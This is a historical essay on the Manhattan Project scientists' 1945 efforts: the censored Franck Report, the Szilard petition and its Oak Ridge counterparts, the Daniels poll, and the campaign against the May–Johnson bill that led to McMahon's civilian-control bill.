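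Other cuts protected no technical secret. The censor removed the statement that the way the world first learned of the bomb might be of "fateful importance", and another that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. He also softened a line about not leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone". His list also included the paragraph urging the government to treat the bomb as a problem of long-range policy. The passage about delaying the race until the United States had a large stockpile is missing from the 1946 version as well, although the Army's list mentions only one word of it. Without that passage, the argument for readers who expected no agreement was much weaker.

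Someone struck out one more sentence so thoroughly, with ink and a row of typed x's, that Wellerstein could not read it on microfilm. In 2014 he found an original copy in the National Archives and was able to read the sentence, though he had some doubt about one word. Franck's group had written that if the United States used the bomb early and without warning, other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany".

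## The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll of July 1945

By early July 1945 Szilard no longer expected to stop the government from bombing Japanese cities. The Army had just barred the Chicago staff from telephoning Los Alamos, and he guessed from this that a test was close. Franck's group had argued mostly from American interests, but Szilard wanted as many scientists as possible to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds. He drafted a petition to Truman and asked the Met Lab's group leaders to circulate it. The Army objected that the petition disclosed the existence of a bomb, although the people reading it worked on the project. Szilard answered that he had been expected to learn the Constitution before becoming a citizen, and that it protects the right to petition.

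### The two Chicago versions

The first version of Szilard's petition, dated 3 July and reprinted as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), ended by asking Truman to rule out using atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It drew 59 signatures, though Szilard later remembered about 53.

The first version was less absolute than its closing request, which left out qualifications Szilard had made earlier in the text. He had written that the United States should not use the bomb, "at least not unless" it published its surrender terms and gave Japan a chance to accept them. If Japan still refused, the United States might have to re-examine its position. Szilard also called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities", and pointed out that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England.

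The Met Lab's leading physicists and many of its biologists signed, but very few chemists did, and Szilard went to the chemistry department to find out why. The chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. This disturbed him because it reminded him of Germans who had asked in the early 1930s what good it would do to oppose the Nazis. The comparison was not very fair, because those Germans were asking whether protest would achieve anything, while the chemists were asking how many people would die. Szilard had not answered the chemists' question in his draft.

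Some people told Szilard they would sign something milder. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he moved the conditions into the request itself. He asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to make the decision himself and weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

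Szilard also removed the comparison with German air raids and warned instead that if rival powers had these weapons without any control, every city would be in danger of sudden destruction. He wrote that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", and that ignoring it would make the weapons harder to bring under control. He had set out to write a purely moral petition, but this argument was close to the one Franck's group had made in June.

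Seventy people signed the final version, including Szilard. He told Compton there were 67, a figure that still appears in some accounts. Szilard thought the increase in signatures over the first version was insignificant, but the milder wording won over some chemists, who made up about a quarter of the 70. Several people who had signed the first version did not sign the final one. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and Nickson signed the final version.

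### Petitions at Oak Ridge

Szilard sent copies of his first version to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and Wigner also took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge. Howard Gest, a young chemist who signed there, searched the National Archives papers more than forty years later to find out how many others had signed. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 18 signatures on a petition dated 13 July and at least 67 on another from Clinton Laboratories, the research laboratory at Oak Ridge. With the 67 he counted for Chicago, the total is about 152. Peter Wyden's *Day One* gives 88 for Oak Ridge, which Gest could not confirm.

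The 18 signers of the 13 July petition agreed with the substance of Szilard's first version but replaced its ending. They would let Truman approve atomic attacks if Japan had received both convincing warnings about a new weapon and a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully. They also wanted America's allies to share responsibility for the decision.

The larger Oak Ridge group asked only that the government describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction" against Japan, and did not mention surrender terms. They argued that this would make the bomb more effective in the current war and help prevent later ones. Gest found no evidence that Szilard ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him.

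Other staff at Clinton Laboratories wrote a counter-petition. They argued that soldiers were part of the nation too and entitled to the weapons the project had designed for them, so the government should use the bomb immediately if it would save even a handful of American lives. They saw no point in a moral argument about one weapon when war itself was immoral. They also complained that Szilard's petition had endangered the project's secrecy.

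### Teller, Oppenheimer and the scientists' right to a say

Szilard hoped Teller would help him at Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which went out with the first version, he admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but gave two reasons for signing it anyway. First, the public did not know that the country faced a choice, so the scientists were the only "sample of the population" able to form an opinion and declare it. Second, many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives, while American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

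Teller decided "to do nothing". In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that nobody could outlaw a single weapon and that the only hope of survival, a slim one, was to get rid of war. People would have to learn that the next war would be fatal, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He thought scientists had no right to a say in the bomb's use just because they happened to have worked out how to build it. That decision belonged to the people as a whole, and he felt entitled to take up only the cause of lifting the secrecy so that they could decide. If Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, he would quit rather than protest.

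Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a handwritten note saying he believed he agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points" (quoted in Wellerstein 2012, *Martian perspectives*). The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos.

Teller later gave a different account, saying that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition and that he regretted taking the advice. Gest accepts that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller, but does not accept Wyden's claim that Oppenheimer banned the petition. Gest also cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who saw evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer had never disagreed about it. The 1945 letter supports Sherwin, since Teller argued his position at length and showed no sign of reluctance. But Teller already knew Oppenheimer's views when he wrote the note, so Oppenheimer may well have persuaded him first.

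In his 2001 memoir, Teller agreed with Szilard that the people who built the bomb had a special responsibility, and with Oppenheimer that they knew too little about the political situation to have a valid opinion. He thought their real failure was that they neither worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo nor sent Truman the technical details. Wellerstein agrees that this was a gap, since project staff put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into working out how it might end the war without bloodshed.

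Teller's argument in 1945 that the people as a whole should decide how to use the bomb was impractical, because the government would keep the bomb secret until it had used it. If the scientists kept quiet, the decision would stay with a few officials. Teller also gave his own opinion about the bomb's use in the same letter in which he denied that scientists should have a say.

The objection he attributed to Oppenheimer is better. The scientists had not seen the intercepted Japanese messages and did not know the invasion plans, and physicists had no special insight into what terms Japan might accept. But Szilard asked Truman to publish terms first and then weigh the moral question personally, without claiming to know what Japan would do. People with limited knowledge of the war could reasonably ask for that, as long as they didn't expect Truman to defer to their judgment.

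### The Daniels poll

While the petitions were circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what the staff thought. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), Daniels polled about 250 scientists, and 150 answered. He asked them which of five procedures came closest to their choice for how "any new weapons that may develop should be used in the Japanese war" (the question is reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe Hiroshima Day*).

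Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the following votes to Compton.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender "before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
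| 3. Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate their effectiveness publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons "as secret as possible" and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll was quick and informal. Daniels took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some people in their groups. Each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, and estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. He gave the date as Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books puts the poll before the New Mexico test, which would fit Thursday, 12 July.

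The results are hard to interpret because nobody defined the second option's "military demonstration in Japan". A voter might have pictured an explosion over an empty area, or an attack on a naval base or even a city. The option's phrase "full use" could suggest that the demonstration was itself a limited use of the bomb in combat, or only that use in combat would come later.

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, counted the second option as military use, added it to the first, and concluded that 61 per cent of the scientists favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second option to the third and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat. Gest calls the magazine's reading correct and Nichols's inaccurate. Both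 totals include the 69 people who chose the second option, and it is impossible to tell from the ballot what they meant.

Compton's reaction shows how open to interpretation the wording was. He told Nichols that he preferred the second option too. He had endorsed the Scientific Panel's case for direct military use a month earlier, so either he had changed his mind or he thought a military demonstration could include an attack.

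Some results don't depend on the disputed phrase. Only 15 per cent chose the most effective military use without any step beforehand, and 13 per cent chose an option that ruled out military use. The remaining 72 per cent wanted some intermediate step but accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender. That was roughly the position of Szilard's final petition, although the poll did not ask about surrender terms.

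### How the petition reached a file and not the President

Several people, especially Franck, told Szilard they would sign only if the petition went to Truman through official channels. Szilard suspected officials would hold it until the war was over, but he gave in and later regretted it.

Szilard handed the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Nichols on 24 July with the Oak Ridge papers and the poll, and urged him to hurry. Nichols, who had promised that Groves would forward the petition to Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany, sent everything to Groves on 25 July. That same day, the order went out to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves kept the papers until 1 August, when a messenger took them to Stimson's office, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

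Groves had been looking for ways to deal with Szilard all month. On July 4, he wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, according to *On July 4, 1945*. Nichols was less worried and recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought the papers generally supported the existing plans and that using official channels would help keep the scientists under control.

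Stimson's assistant Harrison put the papers in a secret file. The Nuclear Museum writes that Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest notes that he had returned on 30 July. In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded why nobody had sent the petition on:

- The proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb.
- The scientists had had an adequate opportunity to give their views through the Scientific Panel.
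- It would serve "no useful purpose" to send the papers to the White House, particularly as Truman was abroad.

The first reason was true in practice, but the point of the petition was to ask Truman to reconsider. The second was weak, because the Panel had sided against the Chicago dissenters in June. Truman's absence hardly mattered, since Harrison had cabled news of the bomb test to Potsdam.

Arneson also described the petition as urging the government not to use the bomb in the present war, and left out the conditions. Gest calls this a blatant distortion. According to *False Dissenters*, Harrison had done something similar in June, when he told Stimson that the Franck Report rejected using the bomb against any enemy country at that time. Officials could dismiss scientists who seemed to oppose the bomb outright more easily than they could explain why the government should not meet the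 scientists' conditions.

Truman would probably have gone ahead even if he had read the petition. Bard, who had left the Navy Department on 1 July, met him and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary, but the plan did not change. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford recalled Truman saying later that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. Truman could then easily have answered that the government had met Szilard's condition, although Szilard could have objected that the terms were hardly detailed, since they did not mention the Emperor's future.

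### Declassification

After Hiroshima, Szilard asked the Manhattan District's officer in Chicago whether he could treat the petition as declassified, and the officer did not object. Szilard then told the White House that he planned to publish it. Groves had the petition reclassified as secret. On 27 August an intelligence officer sent Szilard a three-page letter, stamped secret, explaining that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that could have slowed the work. Szilard complained that the Army's definition of "secret" included anything that might damage the prestige of a government activity.

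The Army also tracked who had signed. Two undated lists, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date each left the project. In a note to Szilard's petition, Gene Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate against signers. That is plausible, but the lists do not show that anyone lost a job or a clearance for signing.

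The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the poll in February 1948, but the petition stayed classified for another nine years. A stamp on Szilard's copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* shows that the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled its classification on 23 July 1957. Gest dates the declassification to September 1958, and the Army's copy of the covering letter has a declassification stamp from November 1961. Officials seem to have released different copies at different times.

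In 1959 the journalists Fletcher Knebel and Charles Bailey asked to see the wartime files. According to *Behind the Story*, officials refused, but let them examine a limited part of the files after Kennedy became President in 1961. Their account appeared in *Look* magazine in 1963 and was reprinted as *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*. It traced the petition's route and quoted Arneson's memorandum on why the petition had stopped at Stimson's office.

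## The campaign against the May–Johnson bill, October to December 1945

In the summer of 1945 George Harrison, whose office filed away the Szilard petition, was also in charge of drafting a law to govern atomic energy after the war. Hardly any of the project's scientists saw the text before it reached Congress that October as the May–Johnson bill. Many of them thought it gave the Army far too much power, and for the first time they could say so in public.

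### From the Bush–Conant plan to a War Department bill

The idea for the bill came from Bush and Conant. In July 1944 they and Irvin Stewart, an administrator in Bush's office, wrote a proposal for controlling atomic energy by law, and Conant gave it to Stimson that September. The Interim Committee asked Harrison for draft legislation in June 1945. He brought in two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, and the committee reviewed their draft on 19 July.

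Royall and Marbury modelled their organisation on the Manhattan Project and wanted experts to run it with as little political interference as possible. Their draft proposed a commission of five civilians and four military officers, who would serve indefinite terms. The President would have only limited power to remove them. Four technical boards would advise the commission, and an administrator and a deputy would run the organisation from day to day. The lawyers revised the draft after the July meeting. They could consult more of the government once Hiroshima had made the project public. The State Department objected because it was still trying to work out an international agreement.

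Accounts differ on whether federal agencies approved the May–Johnson bill. According to Gosling, the affected agencies approved it before Truman urged Congress on 3 October to pass it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that neither the Budget Bureau, which reviewed legislation for the President, nor any other agency had approved it. Perhaps the agencies commented on the August draft but never formally cleared the final version.

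### What the bill said and what its opponents thought it meant

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a thesis based largely on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, describes the bill's provisions and how the scientists interpreted them.

| Subject | What the bill provided | What opponents said it meant |
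|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy who could be serving officers | The Army would supply the administrator and the Navy his deputy, and the part-time commissioners would leave the work to them |
| Research | Full power over any research involving fission or transmutation, on any scale, with an instruction to encourage work in universities and hospitals | A military council could rule every branch of atomic science |
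| Secrecy | Power to stop the release of any information at its source, with long prison sentences for breaches | Wartime security would become permanent, and voters would know too little to judge atomic policy |
| Foreign policy | Nothing about a future international agreement | The United States was preparing for an atomic war |

The commission would also take custody of all ores, plants, processes, patents and technical information in the field.

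The research clause covered transmutation, which means turning one element into another. Nuclear physicists do this routinely, so the commission would have had authority over small university experiments that had nothing to do with bombs.

Accounts differ on how severe the bill's penalties were. Drueding gives a maximum of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking a security rule, and thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information in order to harm the United States. Garisto, in a history for the American Physical Society, gives ten years and $10,000. The House committee softened the security provisions in late October, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the bill.

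The bill did not put the armed forces in charge. The President would appoint the commission with the Senate's consent and could remove its members in the "national interest", and Drueding concludes that the bill was not an overt attempt to seize military control. The charge of "military control" was a prediction that officers would get the top jobs. It was a reasonable prediction, because War Department lawyers had written the bill and their first draft had reserved four seats for officers. The bill also stressed that the administrator must keep his deputy fully informed, which made some readers suspect that the Army and the Navy had agreed to share the two posts.

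The scientists' complaint about the breadth of the bill's powers was stronger, because it didn't depend on guessing who would be appointed. A civilian administrator with those powers could have damaged research just as much.

According to Drueding, the scientists worried most that the bill hardly seemed to consider the possibility of an arms race. They had spent the weeks since Hiroshima discussing how to prevent one. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a scientist abroad would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". Szilard complained that nobody could sensibly discuss the machinery for running atomic energy while some people thought its purpose was to build power plants and others thought it was to attack Russia before Russia attacked the United States.

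### Two months of silence

Soon after the bombings, scientists at the main laboratories began to organise, with separate associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The Chicago group, based at the Met Lab, called itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. These groups shared the Franck Report's view that the secret of the bomb could not last and that preventing an arms race would require international control. They also wanted to know how much wartime secrecy would continue in peacetime.

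For two months the scientists said almost nothing in public. Szilard wrote that December that the War Department had asked them to "exercise the greatest possible reserve". Drueding attributes the request to Groves and thinks it probably reached them through laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton. The Scientific Panel's members also asked their colleagues to trust them and not to try to influence the coming legislation.

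The Army had unintentionally made it easier for the scientists to organise. Garisto points out that gathering researchers in a few large laboratories had connected them as never before. Some also had political experience from the 1930s, when unemployment led scientists to found the American Association of Scientific Workers, which resembled a trade union. By October each large site had an association whose members knew people at the other sites, so news of the bill could travel quickly.

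### The October hearings

May sent the bill to his own Military Affairs Committee, which heard Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant on 9 October and then closed the hearings. All four supported the bill, and nobody testified against it.

At about the same time, Szilard brought copies of the bill back to Chicago, where the Atomic Scientists met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, described their reaction in a letter to William Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association. Anderson admitted that his confidence in the Scientific Panel was shaken. "I believe that these worthy men were duped," he wrote, and he guessed that they had never had a chance to see the bill.

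Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release. They wanted a law passed quickly so that work in the field would not stall, and called the bill "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration". They hoped the telegram would quiet the argument until the Panel met the following week, but many scientists took it as an insult. In July the War Department had set aside the Szilard petition on the ground that the Panel had already given scientists a voice. That defence did not work in October, because scientists who disagreed with the Panel could now go to Congress and the newspapers. The *Chicago Sun* accused the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress.

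By 15 October several scientists were working from an informal headquarters at the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. Largely because of their protests, May's committee agreed to one more day of hearings. The House Military Affairs Committee's full published record, *Atomic Power. Atomic Energy* (1945), is 141 pages long and covers only 9 and 18 October.

Szilard and Anderson testified on the second day, when most of the witnesses had ties to the new associations. Compton also testified and explained why he had not signed the telegram. He objected to the security provisions and regretted that the bill contained so little about the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer still supported the bill, but he wanted an amendment to keep the commission from holding up scientific work.

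The following week the committee narrowed the commission's powers and toned down the security rules. Time's *The Atomic Age* described the committee as "flooded with scientists' protests". The magazine also reported that some scientists were talking about breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

### Why the project's leaders supported the bill

Bush and Conant defended a bill that was close to their own proposal. They and Groves told the House committee that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Most of the bill's opponents also wanted government control, but they objected to how much discretion the bill gave the commission.

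Oppenheimer's support was more hesitant. He told a congressional committee that he didn't know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill", so a wise commission would have almost complete freedom. The bill's opponents worried that an unwise commission would have the same freedom. Time called his support half-hearted, and reported that he did not want total control to become the "pattern for the future". He wanted a law soon so that nuclear physicists could get back to work and the government would have something to build on in negotiations with other countries.

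He was right to worry about delay, since Congress took another ten months to pass a law. But the bill would probably have outlasted the officials he trusted to use it well, and the powers it granted would have been much harder to repeal later than to limit at the start.

Drueding thinks the leaders trusted the War Department because they had worked closely with it for years, while younger scientists knew the Army mainly through its rules. A less flattering explanation was the rumour that Groves had briefed the Panel orally and left out the possibility of military control. Nobody has substantiated it, though Drueding notes that the Panel's later wavering is consistent with it.

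Wartime experience seems to have shaped the laboratories' reactions too. Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalisation, and their scientists opposed the bill most strongly. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won staff the right to talk freely among themselves, many accepted his assurance that the leaders were improving the bill and that public opposition would only hinder them. Higinbotham wrote to Chicago on 16 October, "There is no unanimity of opinion here yet." Personal loyalty to Oppenheimer probably mattered at least as much as the freedom to talk, but the two are hard to separate because he was responsible for both. By the end of the month Los Alamos had agreed to send people to Washington as well.

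Compton disliked both the bill and the campaign against it. In early October he complained to his brother Karl that "Some of our scientific boys" had "helped to muddy the waters" by taking their views to Congress. He thought that scientists who commented on politics should make clear that they spoke as citizens. About 200 supporters of the bill in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, did so by signing an open letter as "private citizens".

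Most of the campaigners ignored Compton's rule. In an article for *Life* on 29 October, David Hill, Eugene Rabinowitch and John Simpson of the Chicago group argued that scientists who had helped bring people into the atomic age had a responsibility to warn and advise them. Compton had a point, because understanding fission does not make anyone an expert on appointing a commission. But his rule was harder to defend because he and his colleagues on the Scientific Panel had themselves been advising the government on policy, as scientists, since June.

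### How the lobbying worked

Representatives from the main laboratories founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in Washington by 31 October. Its most prominent allies were Urey and Edward Condon, a physicist who had briefly been assistant director of Los Alamos in 1943. But younger people did most of the work. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older.

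By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives in relays to meet senators three times a week and explain "just what is at stake". They took politicians to dinner, visited their offices and taught them the basics of atomic physics. Drueding thinks they were optimistic to believe that some physics would make senators competent to write nuclear policy, and some officials told the scientists that they were not competent to discuss it. The lessons were still useful. Members of Congress had no precedents for atomic energy and no settled party positions on it, and many were frightened of it. Hardly anyone outside the War Department except the scientists could answer their questions.

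The campaign was cheap. The scientists supplied most of the money themselves, through dues and collections at the laboratories. Those who came to lobby returned to their jobs after a short stay, so a senator might meet several people who had worked on the bomb instead of one professional lobbyist.

Back at the laboratories, the associations stayed in touch by telegram and telephone and encouraged people across the country to write to Congress. On 23 October sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders sent a telegram protesting against the administrator's broad powers. On 5 November fifty San Diego scientists told their congressmen that the security provisions threatened independent American thought.

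The scientists also gave interviews and briefed reporters. Their slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control!", didn't mention who should run American laboratories, and Garisto calls it somewhat ambiguous. Urey, for instance, used the press attention to call for a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, as Time reported. Most of the campaigners cared more about international control than about the structure of a commission, but the bill gave them a specific demand that Congress could meet.

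The scientists needed allies who could reach people uninterested in physics. That autumn the Federation helped to create the National Committee on Atomic Information, through which labour unions, churches, women's organisations and educational groups could pass material about atomic energy to their members. Civic groups also organised events, including an "Atomic Age Dinner" that Americans United for World Organization held at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York on 28 November. The printed programme, now in a collection at Oregon State University, lists Szilard, Urey, Condon, Oppenheimer and Fermi among the guests of honour, so the quarrel over the bill had not divided the scientists socially. The speakers included Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut who was becoming the campaign's main ally in Congress, and Paul Tibbets, who had flown the plane that bombed Hiroshima.

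On 10 December the Chicago association published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*, a newsletter edited by Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith. It soon dropped "of Chicago" from its title. The *Bulletin* appeared too late to have much effect on the May–Johnson bill, but it gave scientists a regular place to argue about policy in print.

### Allies in the administration and rivals in Congress

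Some of the bill's most effective critics worked for Truman. James Newman, a lawyer and mathematician, ran the science section of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which managed the return to a peacetime economy. Byron Miller, a lawyer in the same office, later wrote a legal history of the fight, *A Law Is Passed* (1948). Both men argued that the bill would put part-time commissioners in charge of an enormous government enterprise and give the President too little authority over them. The Budget Bureau had similar concerns.

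This objection differed from the scientists' fear of the Army and was probably more persuasive to a president. Truman had endorsed a bill that would weaken his own control over the atomic bomb, and his staff could tell him so privately. Newman and Miller also worked with the visiting scientists, so the two arguments supported each other.

In Congress the bill ran into a dispute over which committee would handle atomic energy, a new subject that did not clearly belong to any of them. Two senators had tried to claim the subject a month before the bill appeared. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported that Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the bomb. McMahon introduced his own bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation.

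When May and Johnson tried to send their bill through the two military affairs committees, Vandenberg held it up in the Senate. His plan for a joint committee failed, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee instead and became its chairman on 22 October. McMahon was in his first year as a senator, and Garisto calls him ambitious. Chairing a committee on the biggest subject in Washington was a major opportunity for him, whatever he thought of the bill.

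Newman became the committee's counsel and Condon its scientific adviser. Not all the members sided with the scientists. According to the record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), Vandenberg and Johnson, the sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, attended the second day of the committee's hearings. But McMahon chose the witnesses, and when the hearings opened on 27 November, most of the main ones were scientists.

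In December Szilard told the committee that the project's security policy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, and that the United States could otherwise have used it against Germany. He was probably thinking of 1940, when officials stopped Urey from discussing uranium separation with him and Fermi. His estimate cannot be checked, and he had strong reasons to make it large. But it was shrewd to tell senators who saw secrecy as a way to stay ahead that it had slowed their own country down.

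### Truman's change of mind

May's House Military Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in early November. Its accompanying report, *Atomic Energy Act of 1945* (1945), included additional minority views. The bill never came to a vote in the House, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House". According to Time's *National Affairs*, it was already a "foregone conclusion" that the bill would not pass in that form.

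Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill gradually. Drueding dates the start of the administration's retreat to early November 1945, Garisto says Truman withdrew his support before the end of that month, and Gosling says only that it happened in late 1945. November is therefore the best estimate, though Truman did not publicly commit to a different approach until the end of January 1946, in his *Letter to Senator McMahon*.

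Popular histories usually give the scientists most of the credit. Garisto writes that their lobbying "paid off" with Truman's withdrawal. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says more cautiously that Congress, and eventually the President, rejected the bill for giving the military too much power, an argument the scientists in particular had pressed.

The order of events suggests that the scientists deserve much of the credit in the House. On 9 October May's committee had finished its hearings and was ready to move on. Within two weeks it had heard the bill's opponents and was rewriting the text, and there is no other obvious reason for the change. In the Senate, though, Vandenberg's obstruction had little to do with the scientists, who had barely seen the bill when he began and had no national organisation until the end of the month. If the Senate's military affairs committee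 had taken the bill up quickly, with the support of the President, the War Department, Bush, Conant and three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, Congress could well have passed it before the Federation existed.

The other opponents probably would not have defeated the bill alone either. Vandenberg's delay gave nobody a reason to reject it. Newman, Miller and the Budget Bureau might have persuaded Truman to ask for more authority over the commission, but amendments could have given him that and left most of the secrecy and research provisions in place. The scientists made the bill controversial. They also gave McMahon witnesses and a simple issue on which to oppose the War Department, military against civilian control, although that framing exaggerated what was in the bill. Truman most likely changed his mind because the bill had become a public embarrassment just as his own advisers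 were telling him it was badly designed.

By December opposition to the bill in the Senate was so strong that Senate leaders did not bring it up for discussion. The Interim Committee, officially discharged the month before, met once more to consider amendments. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill.

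## The McMahon Act and what civilian control meant in law, 1945–46

S. 1717, the bill McMahon introduced on 20 December 1945, would have put atomic energy under a commission of five full-time members, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The government would own all fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release a lot of energy in a chain reaction. The commission would keep the finished bombs, and the armed forces would have no formal role in supervising the commission. Newman and Miller, the administration lawyers who had criticised the May–Johnson bill, drafted much of S. 1717.

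The scientists wanted to free research as much as to keep the Army out. The first section of the original McMahon bill, as quoted in a history from Y-12, one of the wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge, promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information. A later section would have let scientists publish basic research, while the government continued to prosecute spies under the existing Espionage Act. According to President and the Bomb, this first version represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists.

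The plan depended on distinguishing basic science from technical information, which was hard to do. For example, physicists would normally publish a result like Fermi's 1940 graphite measurement, but Szilard had good reason to want it kept secret.

### What the senators heard

McMahon's special committee had eleven members. It held hearings almost daily from 27 November until he introduced the bill, so much of the best-known scientific testimony came before the bill did. A newspaper clipping in Szilard's papers describes McMahon advising an Army captain, who was taking notes, to get a transcript of Szilard's testimony and pass it to Groves.

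The physicist Philip Morrison testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy on 6 December. He had worked on reactors at the Met Lab and on the core of the bomb at Los Alamos. In July 1945 he went to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, to help assemble the bombs, and in September he went to Japan to study their effects. According to the hearing record, six senators attended.

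Morrison began with the ordinary bombing of Japan. On Tinian he had often sat on a coral ridge and watched B-29s take off every fifteen seconds for an hour and a half. Sending them took tens of thousands of specialists and tankers full of fuel, and they could burn many square miles of a city in one raid. For the atomic attacks, about 25 people from Los Alamos worked in a few huts, and a single plane carried the bomb. Morrison said he could imagine a thousand atomic bombs, but that not even the United States could build a thousand Tinians to do the same damage with ordinary bombs.

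At Hiroshima, Morrison had lunch with the district's chief medical officer, who was still wearing splints. Of the city's 300 registered doctors, more than 260 had been unable to help the injured, and the blast had put 26 of its 33 modern fire stations out of action. Morrison used these figures to explain why he called the bomb a weapon of saturation. In an ordinary attack, firefighters and doctors can respond, but at Hiroshima they were killed or hurt in the same instant as everyone else. He also described people who crawled out of their houses almost uninjured and died of radiation sickness two or three weeks later.

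A Japanese official had told Morrison's party, "All this from one bomb; it is unendurable." Morrison said he later came to understand this. The great fire raids gave some warning, and people in Nagoya could feel safe on a night when Kobe was burning. After Hiroshima, anyone in Japan had reason to fear every lone plane.

Morrison said much less about politics. He was convinced that the world could not allow another war, and he wanted domestic policy to assume that international control would come soon. Senator Thomas Hart, a retired admiral, asked what he meant by acting immediately. Morrison answered that no great industries or regional economies depended on atomic energy yet, but that in ten years they would, and control would then be much harder to introduce. He did not recommend who should run a commission.

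The questions show how much the senators had to learn. Eugene Millikin of Colorado repeatedly asked whether lead could protect rescue workers, until Morrison told him that a lead suit would have to weigh 50 tons. When Hart asked where lead was mined, Millikin admitted that, as a Westerner, he was interested in the subject. McMahon stopped several lines of questioning, including one on germ warfare, because the answers might be secret.

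Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, called Morrison "the most eloquent witness that I have ever heard". The scientists were fighting Johnson's bill, so his praise suggests that the testimony settled little about the law. Morrison had also said that a future attack with atomic rockets might kill a third of the American population on the first day. A senator could take this as a reason to seek international control as fast as possible, or equally as a reason for the government to guard all knowledge about the bomb.

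### Groves's objections and the Canadian spy case

The committee started hearings on the bill itself in January 1946 and continued them into April (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Groves opposed the bill. As Gosling recounts, he thought it weak on security, objected to civilian custody of the bombs and wanted a larger role for the armed forces. He also wanted part-time commissioners, because he expected more eminent people to accept a part-time post. Newman and Miller had criticised the same arrangement in the May–Johnson bill.

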